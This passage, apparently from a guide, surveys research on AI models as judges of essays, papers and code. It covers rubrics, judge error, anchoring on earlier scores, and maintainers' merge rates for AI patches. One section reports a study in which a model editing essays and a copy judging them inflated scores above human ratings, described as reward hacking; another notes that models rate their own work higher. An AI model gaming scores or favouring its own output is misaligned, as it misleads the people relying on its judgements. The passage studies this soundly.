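The estimate can be very rough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when the judge is bad at telling good work from bad, because the denominator is then close to zero. Here the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the pass rate changes the answer by almost five points. If the judge happened to pass 90 of the 100 drafts, the formula would estimate that 71% were ready.

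For the same reason, a low rate of reported defects is hard to trust. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the work of other AI systems handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often it raised false alarms. If it reported none, we would still know almost nothing about how many there were.

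Jain and colleagues tried two ways to correct for lenient judges, the simpler of which was to have the 14 models vote. A majority vote caught only 19% of the invalid comments, since most of the models were lenient in the same way. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four models objected raised this to 31%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid comments.

Their other method extends the formula above to many judges at once. Each of the 14 models judged comments from all 14, which gave 196 approval rates. A program then estimated each model's share of valid comments and each judge's two error rates by finding the values that best reproduced those 196 rates. The estimates also had to match the human labels for the models whose comments the experts had checked.

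Without any of those labels, the method's estimate of a model's share of valid comments could be wrong by 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model's comments, it did about as well as the best vote. With labels for five models' comments, its largest error averaged 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best vote. The experts spent about 200 hours labelling the comments from five models.

The method assumes that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate whoever wrote the comments, which may not be true for a new model that makes subtler errors. It also estimates only how many of a model's comments are valid, so a student can't use it to decide whether to follow a particular comment.

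## Do rubrics make AI judgements reliable?

Graders may disagree about an essay because they have different ideas of what a 3 out of 5 means. A rubric is meant to prevent this by telling every grader what to look for and what each score stands for. AI graders with the same rubric agree very closely when they also have a correct answer to compare the work with. Essays rarely have a correct answer, and AI graders with only a rubric often give very different scores.

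### How a model grades with a rubric

Grading with a full rubric takes five steps:

1. Someone chooses the criteria, such as argument and clean copy.
2. They describe what work at each level looks like.
3. The model quotes the passages that bear on each criterion.
4. It compares those passages with the descriptions and picks a level for each criterion.
5. A rule combines the levels into one result.

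For the bus essay, the model would quote the two contradictory claims about passenger numbers and give the argument the lowest level. The writer could then check the score by seeing whether both claims are in the essay and whether they conflict. Many graders leave out the quotations and return only numbers.

A simpler method is to ask for one overall score, which the model picks with all the criteria in mind. A checklist goes the other way and replaces levels with yes-or-no items, such as "Does the essay give a figure for each prediction?" The usual rule for combining the items is a weighted average:

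score = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here v is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and w is the weight of the item. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) uses this rule to score AI answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Each question has its own checklist, which every judge uses. When the checklists replaced scores on a few broad qualities, the correlation between AI judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. The researchers haven't yet compared the scores with human experts', and judges can agree perfectly even when a checklist contains the wrong questions. For example, the bus essay would pass "Does it state a claim?" and "Does it give reasons?" even though it contradicts itself.

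The range of the scoring scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people and models score the same 150 items on three scales. The models' scores agreed with people's most closely on the 0-to-5 scale and least closely on the 0-to-10 scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that more detailed instructions tend to keep a model's scores steadier when the prompt is reworded.

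### When the choice of judge hardly mattered

The best evidence for rubrics comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026). A powerful model first extracted the questions, official answers and any marking criteria from the published files of Taiwanese national exams. Lin then ran two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort (how much work a model does before it answers). All six versions answered 24 open-ended questions. Each version then graded all six sets of answers, a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers three times, which made 3,456 grades in total.

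Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More effort raised the marks Luna's answers received from 79% to 93%, but changed the marks either model gave as a judge by at most 0.6 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are more powerful, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper models.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable and near 0 if the score depends on who is grading. It was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with only the official answer, so the criteria and levels added almost nothing. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.63 and scores rose by 7 percentage points. The models could still separate good and bad answers to a maths question, presumably because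 they could solve it themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the gap between good and bad answers shrank to about a third.

The study is therefore mostly evidence that answer keys help. Seven of the 24 questions asked for prose essays and had no official answer. The six essays on each of these questions scored within four percentage points of one another, even when the rubric had 26 levels. No human marked the essays, so it is unclear whether they were equally good or the models were unable to tell them apart.

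### Why judges still disagree about essays

In Sunkavalli's audit of 12 AI graders, described earlier, all the models also used the same rubric, but the choice of model explained 16.7% of the variation in scores for the Brazilian essays. That percentage isn't fully comparable with Lin's 0.2%, because Lin's answers to 24 different questions vary more than essays on a few topics, which makes the judges' share of the variation look smaller. But the average marks also differed much more in Sunkavalli's audit, where they covered 22% of the scale, while those from Lin's 12 judges, including the powerful ones, were all within about 4% of it.

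A vaguer rubric is an unlikely explanation, because the Brazilian rubric has five official criteria with six levels each, more detail than most of the Taiwanese questions had. Lin also included six questions with no published rubric, mostly essays. On these, the judges' scores for the same answer differed by 8 percentage points on average, about as much as with detailed rubrics, so something other than the rubric must have kept the scores close.

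The type of task is a better explanation. Li and colleagues measured the reliability of the average score from a panel of six models. It was above 0.96 for judging how toxic a statement is or how similar two sentences are, but only about 0.6 for judging the quality of summaries and chatbot replies. A panel of 12 people reached about 0.9 on the last two tasks. Larger panels are always more reliable, but panel size can't explain the whole gap.

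Models don't always disagree about open-ended writing, however. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) had three older models score 141 literature reviews by graduate students on nine criteria. The models' scores agreed more with one another than with the human experts' scores. The gap was especially large for the use of connecting words, where the models' scores consistently differed from the experts' by more than a point on a ten-point scale.

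The source of the texts probably matters as well. AI models wrote all the answers in Lin's study, and most were good, which left strict and lenient judges less to disagree about. Sunkavalli's essays came from students and ranged from weak to strong. The judges were also more varied, with models from four companies instead of two. None of these studies gave the same judges both kinds of text with the same rubric, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. A writer's draft is human work, uneven and without an answer key, so the near-perfect agreement in the exam study is a poor guide to how closely AI judges will agree on it.

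### Simple rubrics and divided ones

If models struggle with a long rubric, it might help to divide it into smaller questions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this at RAND, an American research organisation. They compared five ways to apply a rubric on four sets of work that experts had already graded:

- 235 argumentative essays by school students;
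- 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, graded by how far the chatbot complied;
- 48 answers to specialist biology questions;
- 70 attempts by AI systems to order DNA online.

The table shows the average error of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as a percentage of the scale. The researchers used either a checklist or separate criteria on each set, but not both.

| | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
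|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric, one request | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| Rubric rewritten in more detail by a model | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Checklist, one item per request | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Instructions tuned by software | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The original rubric did best on three of the four sets. On the biology answers, the checklist helped the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26% to 16%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12% to 14%. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

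An error of 13% on the essays is about two-thirds of a point on their six-point scale. With the original rubric, GPT-4.1's error was about three percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants who graded a sample of the essays. This accuracy may be good enough to compare large groups of essays, but a single essay could easily end up on the wrong side of a cutoff score.

These results don't rule out scoring each criterion separately. For the split rubric, a model also rewrote the criteria, and Dev and colleagues set the weights using artificial essays. Either change could have made the scores worse.

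Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) more often changed one thing at a time in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. In one task, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B judged how well AI-written texts followed their instructions. The table shows how closely each model's ranking matched that of human experts who used the same kind of scoring. The measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

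| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| One overall score, with three marked examples | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Checklist, one item per request | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Checklist, all items in one request | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When a model received the whole checklist at once, it marked almost every item as "yes". Asking about each item separately fixed most of this problem, but the checklist still did slightly worse than an overall score.

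On school essays, GPT-4o came closer to human scores on every criterion when it had three marked examples, more context and a separate request for each criterion. Compared with scoring all the criteria together, the smallest gain was for content (0.696 to 0.698) and the largest was for word choice (0.44 to 0.55). The examples and context didn't always help Llama, and on one set of essays they made three of its scores worse.

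There is fairly consistent support for asking an AI to judge each criterion in a separate request. In Sunkavalli's test, this roughly halved the halo effect, in which the judgement of one criterion influences the others. In the study by Wang and colleagues, it slightly improved agreement with humans. A writer using a chatbot can do the same by asking about the argument in one chat and the evidence in another.

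### Fifty bioscience essays

A good rubric can still give unreliable marks if the surrounding conversation changes. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, took 50 essays by first-year bioscience students at a British university and had two versions of ChatGPT mark them. The rubric had seven weighted criteria, and the average human mark was 66 out of 100. This is how far the models' averages were from it under four conditions:

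| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only, each essay on its own | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Rubric only, essays one after another in the same chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Human marks added | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Human marks and feedback added | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

GPT-5.1 gave the same essays about 11 more marks when it graded them one after another in a single chat. Kay and colleagues couldn't explain the increase.

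The averages also hide large errors. On individual essays, the models' overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. On content alone, GPT-4o's average was 16 marks too high in one condition, but errors on different criteria partly cancelled out in the total. The models were fairly consistent when they marked the same essay again, so repeating the request wouldn't have revealed the problem.

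The models' marks were also strongly compressed. On average, the models gave about 66 to an essay that a human had marked at 50, and about 67 to one marked at 80. Only one person had marked each essay, so luck in the human marks explains some of this, but a one-mark difference between a weak essay and an excellent one is useless to a student who wants to know how good their work is.

Kay and colleagues suspect that vague level descriptions partly cause compression, since a model may not be able to distinguish "excellent" from "outstanding". The essay rubric in the RAND study has the same weakness. It describes critical thinking as "outstanding" at level 6, "strong" at 5 and "competent" at 4. But when a model rewrote that rubric with more explicit rules, the scores got no better. Clearer descriptions are still worth writing, because a person can check them against the text, but they may not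 fix compression.

### Star ratings in the classroom

*Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (Zheldibayeva, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) examines how students use this kind of grading. In five American schools, 143 students wrote assignments with CyberScholar, an AI tool that comments on drafts and gives up to four stars for each criterion in the teacher's rubric. The researchers used observation, surveys and interviews, and didn't measure whether the ratings were accurate or whether the writing improved.

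Most students liked the detailed comments, and some said the stars showed them where to focus. Students at one school submitted the same text twice and got different ratings. One of them wrote that this "made me unsure of what score my paper should have actually gotten".

The teachers disagreed about the stars. One thought they motivated students, who treated them as feedback, whereas a mark from the teacher tempted some to settle for their first draft. Another said the stars distracted students from the comments, and worried that strong students with three stars out of four would stop reading. Butler found a similar problem with grades. A score is more informative when it is tied to a rubric, but students can still look at the score and skip the rest.

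### A rubric for the bus essay

A rubric for drafts has to show how good the work is now and what to work on next. It can do both if the levels stay fixed and the priorities are in a separate column. This one is for the bus essay. Levels 2 and 4 fall between the descriptions.

| | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Newspaper's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Readers can't tell what the writer proposes | The proposal becomes clear by the end | The opening states the proposal clearly | 3 |
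| Argument | Two main claims contradict each other | No contradictions, but a step is missing | Every step supports the conclusion | 3 |
| Evidence | Nothing supports the main predictions | Some predictions have support | Figures from similar cities support each prediction | None |
| Clean copy | Errors in most paragraphs | A few errors | No errors a reader would notice | 5 |

The bus essay gets 5 for its claim and 1 for everything else. These levels are the same two weeks before the deadline and one hour before it, but the priorities change:

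| | Level now | Priority with two weeks left | Priority with one hour left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 5 | Keep | Keep |
| Argument | 1 | First, together with evidence | First: cut the contradiction |
| Evidence | 1 | First, together with argument | Leave |
| Clean copy | 1 | Last | Second |

Lowering the levels for a draft, perhaps to be kind, can hide the writer's progress. On fixed levels, the draft essay gets 5, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 2. Suppose the writer then spends a week finding figures and removing the contradiction, but hasn't corrected the typing errors. The essay now gets 5, 3, 5 and 1, an average of 3.5. If the AI had added two points to each criterion for the draft, up to the maximum of 5, the draft would have got 5, 3, 3 and 3. That also averages 3.5, so when the normal levels applied near the deadline, a week of good work would seem to have achieved nothing.

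The average still can't show whether the essay is ready. Compare that version with one in which the writer did no research, but cut the contradiction and corrected every error in the last hour:

| | Claim | Argument | Evidence | Clean copy | Average | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researched, errors remain | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | No |
| Cut and corrected | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | Yes |

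The researched version offers readers more and may become the better essay, but only the other version is ready for this newspaper. An AI applying this rubric should therefore report the levels and check each against its minimum, instead of relying on the average.

### What a rubric leaves out

Even with this rubric, a model could pass an essay that the editor should reject. It could give 5 for evidence to an essay full of invented figures, because the description requires only that figures be present, so someone has to look them up. The newspaper may also have printed a similar piece last week, which the model couldn't learn from the essay.

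A rubric written with standard essays in mind can be unfair to unusual work. A bus driver's account of one morning's arguments over fares might persuade more readers than a standard essay, yet score only 1 for its claim because it never states a proposal.

The writer can catch such cases by asking the model for an overall judgement in a separate chat and comparing it with the rubric's result. If the two disagree, the model may have made a mistake, or the rubric may be missing something. The writer can ask for the passages behind each judgement to decide which it is. If the rubric needs a new criterion, the writer needs to rescore earlier versions of the essay before comparing them with the latest one.

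## Can an AI judge tell a draft from a revised version?

Rescoring an earlier version helps only if the scores depend on the text. A judge of readiness should give a better version a higher score and an unchanged version the same score, regardless of any other information in the prompt. AI judges often notice improvements they can count or check, but including an earlier failing score in the prompt can lower the score they give an unchanged text.

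### First drafts and final versions of research papers

Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, had four open models score papers from EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. The collection covers 2,054 submissions and includes both the draft that reviewers read and the camera-ready version, which authors prepare for publication after review. These are the average scores on the conference's five-point scale:

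| | Initial draft | Camera-ready | Camera-ready, authors' names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.84 | 3.84 | 3.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.66 | 3.70 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.81 | 3.84 | 3.88 |

The first two columns are nearly equal, partly because the camera-ready versions included their authors' names and affiliations. Three of the four models scored the same paper lower with this information than without it, which hid a small gain from revision. With this information removed, the two larger models scored the camera-ready versions 0.12 and 0.07 points higher than the drafts. The smaller models' gains could be due to chance.

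The average gain of 0.12 could reflect larger gains in only some papers. It would be about the same if a quarter of them had gained half a point and the rest nothing. Nobody had people score both versions, so we don't know how large the gain should have been. The revisions were substantial, though. In a typical paper, edits amounted to about 31% of the text in sections such as methods and results, and 13% in the introduction and conclusion.

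These were complete papers that their authors revised after review. A half-written essay and its finished version differ much more, so a judge should find them easier to tell apart, but this study didn't test that. Stronger models might also detect more differences than these four did.

### Rejected papers, revised and scored again

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated peer review with DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewers. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, used the reviews to revise papers that averaged below 6 out of 10. DeepSeek-R1 then scored them again. The average rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 papers by human authors, and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 papers by an AI system.

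Some of this gain is probably regression to the mean, since the papers were selected for their low scores from DeepSeek-R1. The average score rose by 0.30 points with DeepSeek-R1, but by only 0.19 with Qwen3, 0.10 with GPT-4o and not at all with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, none of which were used to select the papers.

Style may explain some of the rest. When the researchers had a model polish 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. A model also wrote all the revisions, so DeepSeek-R1 may have scored them higher for their new wording as well as for better content.

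The revisions did fix some real problems. Two of the researchers went through the AI-written papers issue by issue, leaving out 56 complaints that rewriting couldn't fix, such as missing comparisons. They found improvements on 81 of the remaining 174 issues, or 47%, though the paper's own counts seem to leave 194 issues, which would make it 42%. But the complaints they left out may decide whether a paper is ready. The AI system had also predicted its results instead of running experiments, which rewriting couldn't fix either.

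About 5% of the human-written papers still hadn't passed after five revisions. Their average score from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.49 to 5.61. Human reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and a leading conference had accepted one of them. An author whose score stays flat can't tell whether the revisions failed or the judge scores that kind of paper too low.

### How much of a gain is noise?

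*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Seven models each wrote data science projects and graded projects by all seven against a 26-item rubric. The average score rose from 59% to 76% over two revisions. Some of the improvement was easy to see, because the graders received a report on whether the code ran.

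But scoring each version once is an unreliable way to judge a single revision. When the same grader scored the same final project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, while the second revision raised the average score by only 5 points. Alexander estimates that about half of the difference between rounds was within the grader's noise. An essay that goes from 71 to 74 may therefore be no better. Scoring each version four times and comparing the averages would roughly halve the random error.

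Models also scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other models did. If a chatbot has rewritten an essay, a different model should therefore judge it.

### Successive drafts by students

*eRevise+RF* (2025) describes an automatic system that scores students' use of evidence and gives them feedback over three drafts. The researchers compared its counts with those of human annotators on 516 essays:

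| Average pieces of evidence | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human count | 2.20 | 2.79 | 2.93 |
| System's count | 2.56 | 3.19 | 3.34 |

The system counted about 0.4 too many each time, but it estimated the gains at 0.63 and 0.15, close to the annotators' 0.59 and 0.14. Consistent leniency cancels out when the same judge scores both versions, so it is best to rescore the old version if the judge model has changed.

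The system checked for specific content, as GPT-4o did when it scored both drafts in the FeedbackWriter trial by Lu and colleagues. It is harder to notice that two paragraphs of the bus essay no longer contradict each other, and neither study tested that kind of improvement separately.

### When the judge sees an earlier score

Anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a new judgement. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested it by having eight models score the same texts under three conditions:

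- with no information about the text's history;
- with a note that the text was a revision;
- with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score.

The 20 texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, five of each. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. The scale ran from 0 to 5, and 4 was a pass. The researchers picked the earlier scores at random from below the pass mark, so these scores contained no information about quality, though the models weren't told this. The table shows how the third condition changed the results compared with no information:

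| | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores, although the drop was tiny for two of them. The two rises in pass rate could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 22 more texts in every hundred would fail because of a number unrelated to them.

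The average drop was only 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. Code may give a judge something more definite to check, but with only five code reviews this is a guess.

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. On one piece of creative writing, an earlier 1.0 affected GPT-4.1's judgment in much the same way as a 3.9, so perhaps only the earlier failure mattered. On a summary, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one. The researchers didn't test earlier scores above the pass mark, so we don't know whether a pass would raise the next score.

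### Two remedies that didn't reduce the drop

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two simple remedies with GPT-4.1 on that summary. In one, they told the model to work through the criteria step by step, and in the other, they told it to disregard earlier scores and revision information.

| | No information | With earlier score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 4.25 | 3.82 | 0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | 0.63 |
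| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.46 |

Neither remedy reduced the drop. Step-by-step analysis raised the score when the model had no information about the text's history, but hardly changed it when the model saw an earlier score. The warning raised both scores by similar amounts.

The warning worked better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories. Seeing a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% with or without the label. A warning may be worth trying if the history has to stay in the prompt, but it is safer to leave the earlier score out.

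### Does the word "revision" matter?

In the cases the researchers report separately, telling the judge that a text was a revision affected the score less than also giving it the earlier score. GPT-4.1 gave the piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no information about its history, 4.80 when told it was a revision, and 4.36 when also given the earlier score. The researchers chose this text because the effect on it was strong, so telling the judge about a revision probably matters less for most other texts.

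GPT-4.1 also rechecked 222 messages that another model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 48 of them with no information, 51 with the revision note, and only 25 when it also saw the old label. The difference between 48 and 51 is too small to mean much.

An older study also found small effects from showing a judge how an answer had been revised. Ye, Wang and colleagues (*Justice or Prejudice?*, 2024) had six models score revised answers with and without the revision history. With the history, average scores rose for four models and fell for two, by at most 0.3 points.

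People seem to react more strongly when the history includes a failure. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) asked 133 novice reviewers to assess 19 machine learning papers, and told about half the reviewers that a leading conference had rejected the paper. Those reviewers gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale. For both people and models, learning that a text received a bad verdict may do much more harm than learning that it was revised.

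### Revising in one long conversation

Someone who revises with a chatbot usually creates the third of these conditions without meaning to. Suppose the writer of the bus essay gets 2 out of 5, spends a week on research and pastes the new version into the same chat. The old score and criticisms are still there and may make the new score too low. The writer may then keep working on an essay that is ready.

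A long conversation can also push scores up. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays five times, while another copy of the model gave feedback and scores. The scores rose well above those of human raters, who thought the last versions had got slightly worse. But when GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

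The inflation was worst when the editor and the judge shared the same history, as when one chatbot edits and judges in a single chat. It was weaker with GPT-4, and newer models may be less prone to it. But in the bioscience study described earlier, GPT-5.1 also gave higher marks when it graded essays one after another in the same chat. Since the error can raise or lower scores, a fixed adjustment won't correct it.

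### When an earlier score is evidence

An earlier score contains information if a competent person gave it. The scores Kapetanovic and colleagues used were random numbers, so any reaction to them was a mistake.

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, gave models the scores that specialists had agreed on for 98 health research papers. Llama 3.1 405B matched the specialists' score on 64% of papers without seeing it and on 84% after seeing it. The models didn't simply copy the score they were given, because when the researchers supplied every possible score in turn, the final score matched the supplied one only 32% of the time.

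This shows that a correct score can help, but a writer rarely knows whether an earlier score was correct. Such a score deserves weight if it comes from someone who knows the standard and applies to the same text. If the newspaper's editor rejected the bus essay this morning and the writer hasn't changed it, the rejection is excellent evidence that the essay isn't ready. A rejection from before the week of research is much weaker evidence about the new version.

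It is best to withhold the editor's score, even a good one, until the AI has given its own. If the AI sees the editor's score first, its agreement is no longer a second opinion. The writer can compare the two scores afterward.

### The same text under another file name

A file name can also affect the score. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the file name, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_ChatGPT".

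The average effects were small, mostly 0.2 points or less, but they were larger on some texts. For an extract from a book, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring file names was 0.85 points for Claude, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.39 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The direction of the effect also varied by text. Gemini gave the book extract 0.35 points less under the name "Chen" than under "Sergey", but gave an exam answer 0.24 points more under "Chen".

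Popov found a similar pattern in 90 AI-written texts. Some of the file names in that study ended in "_v2", but he reports no separate average for them, so it isn't clear how a name like "essay_final_v7" affects a score. He also had to put the names in the prompt as text, and a small test suggested that uploading a file can change the effect. A neutral file name is easy to use and avoids any effect a version label might have.

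### Judge the work first, then read the history

These results support a practical rule, which is to judge the quality of the work without its history, then use the history to describe progress and choose advice. A writer can follow it in four steps:

1. Start a new chat with the text, its bar and the rubric. Leave out names, earlier scores, earlier comments and any mention of revision.
2. Ask for a verdict, and repeat the request in other new chats if a few points matter.
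3. Judge the older version in the same way, with the same model and instructions.
4. Give the AI the earlier comments and the time left, and ask what has improved and what to do next.

An AI product could do this for the user by sending the text to a separate judge that can't see the conversation. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that conferences could similarly hide a paper's past rejections until reviewers have formed an opinion.

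The writer can also ask a judge which of two unlabelled versions is better. This may reveal a difference too small to affect separate scores, but the answer can depend on which version comes first. When Ye and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the models kept the same choice only 57% to 83% of the time. The writer should ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat a changed answer as a tie.

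The history can change the verdict if it reveals a fact about the work. For example, the judge needs to know if an earlier reader discovered that a passenger figure in the bus essay was invented. That figure would be just as false in a first draft. The judge learns nothing about the text from a note like "this is my seventh attempt."

To describe progress, the AI can take each earlier problem and compare the relevant passages in both versions, as Li, Gu and colleagues did when they checked revisions by hand. For the bus essay after a week of research, the result might be:

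| Earlier problem | Old version | New version | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction about passenger numbers | Paragraphs 2 and 5 conflict | Both predict a rise | Fixed |
| No evidence for the predictions | No figures | Figures from two cities | Much better, if the figures are right |
| Typing errors | About forty | About forty | None |

The essay is much improved, but typos still keep it below the newspaper's standard. The writer should check the figures and proofread, and can leave the argument alone.

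Counting edits would be a worse measure, since correcting one argument may take a dozen small changes. McNamara (2026), in *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*, tested whether models could group such changes into meaningful revisions, using 113 pairs of drafts and revisions by undergraduates. With instructions alone, no model did better than a simple rule that groups nearby edits. A model trained for the task did slightly better. If a chatbot reports "fifteen improvements", the writer should ask which earlier problems they solved.

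## When is code ready to merge?

A computer can check within minutes whether a program gives the expected results, which it can't do for other work, such as an essay. But code can pass every test and still not be ready to merge.

### From patch to merge

Suppose a city's ticket app should let people travel free from the age of 65, but charges passengers who are exactly 65. Someone reports the problem, which programmers call an issue. A programmer then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Here, the patch might only replace "over 65" with "65 or over". The programmer opens a pull request to ask the project to merge the patch into the shared version of the program. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the patch and either merges it or requests changes.

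Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that check the main one. One test might check that a 65-year-old's fare is zero. It should fail before the patch and pass afterwards. Another might check the fare of a 30-year-old, and should pass both times.

These tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A careless patch that made travel free from 60 would pass both, and the city would lose money on everyone aged 60 to 64. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one particular fix may reject other fixes that work. If a test looks for the exact words "Free travel", it will fail a correct patch that displays "No charge".

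On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, programmers can show that their work is unfinished by opening a draft pull request. Nobody can merge the draft until someone marks it as ready for review, according to GitHub's *Draft pull requests* (2019). Marking it ready also requests reviews from the people who own that part of the code, and the author can later turn it back into a draft, as GitHub's *Changing the stage of a pull request* explains.

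An AI reviewer with access to GitHub can therefore look up whether the author considers the work finished, instead of having to ask.

### Maintainers and the automated grader

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written code that passes its tests. The code was written to resolve issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch. An automated grader then runs the tests that the patch should make pass and the tests that it shouldn't break, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

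Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches much as they would review real pull requests. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

METR included only reviews of patches that had passed the automated grader in its main analysis, and counted patches that had failed as rejected. To check that this was fair, it showed the maintainers 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues. The grader had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of those issues.

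The maintainers would have merged 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge for 34% of issues scored 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' results were about 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's, compared with 35 points without it.

Those two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. So maintainers would have accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that passed, compared with nearly seven in ten human patches.

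The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest has a higher standard, weaker tests or just a stricter maintainer.

### Why working code was rejected

The maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed at their core function, as the free-from-60 patch would. Others broke something else, which could happen if the ticket app also used the age limit to decide who could buy a cheaper annual pass. The least serious category was code quality, which covered patches that were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

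The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejected patches had functional errors, not just style problems. METR had also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though a real project might have required tests.

A pass rate can hide improvement in code that still gets rejected. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would previously have failed the automated grader now had only quality problems.

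The most important limitation is that the agents had no chance to revise. Human programmers usually get comments and try again, but the maintainers were in effect reviewing each agent's first attempt, which the benchmark had counted as solved. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

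The reviews also differed from normal ones because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, the issues were old, and some maintainers may have recognised the human patches. All five models are now more than a year old.

### Ninety per cent done and still not ready

METR also asked the maintainers to rate how far each patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%. The results for the human patches look odd at first:

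| Human patches | |
|---|---|
| Average progress towards mergeable | About 90% |
| Patches rated at 80% progress or more | About 85% |
| Patches the maintainers would merge | About 68% |

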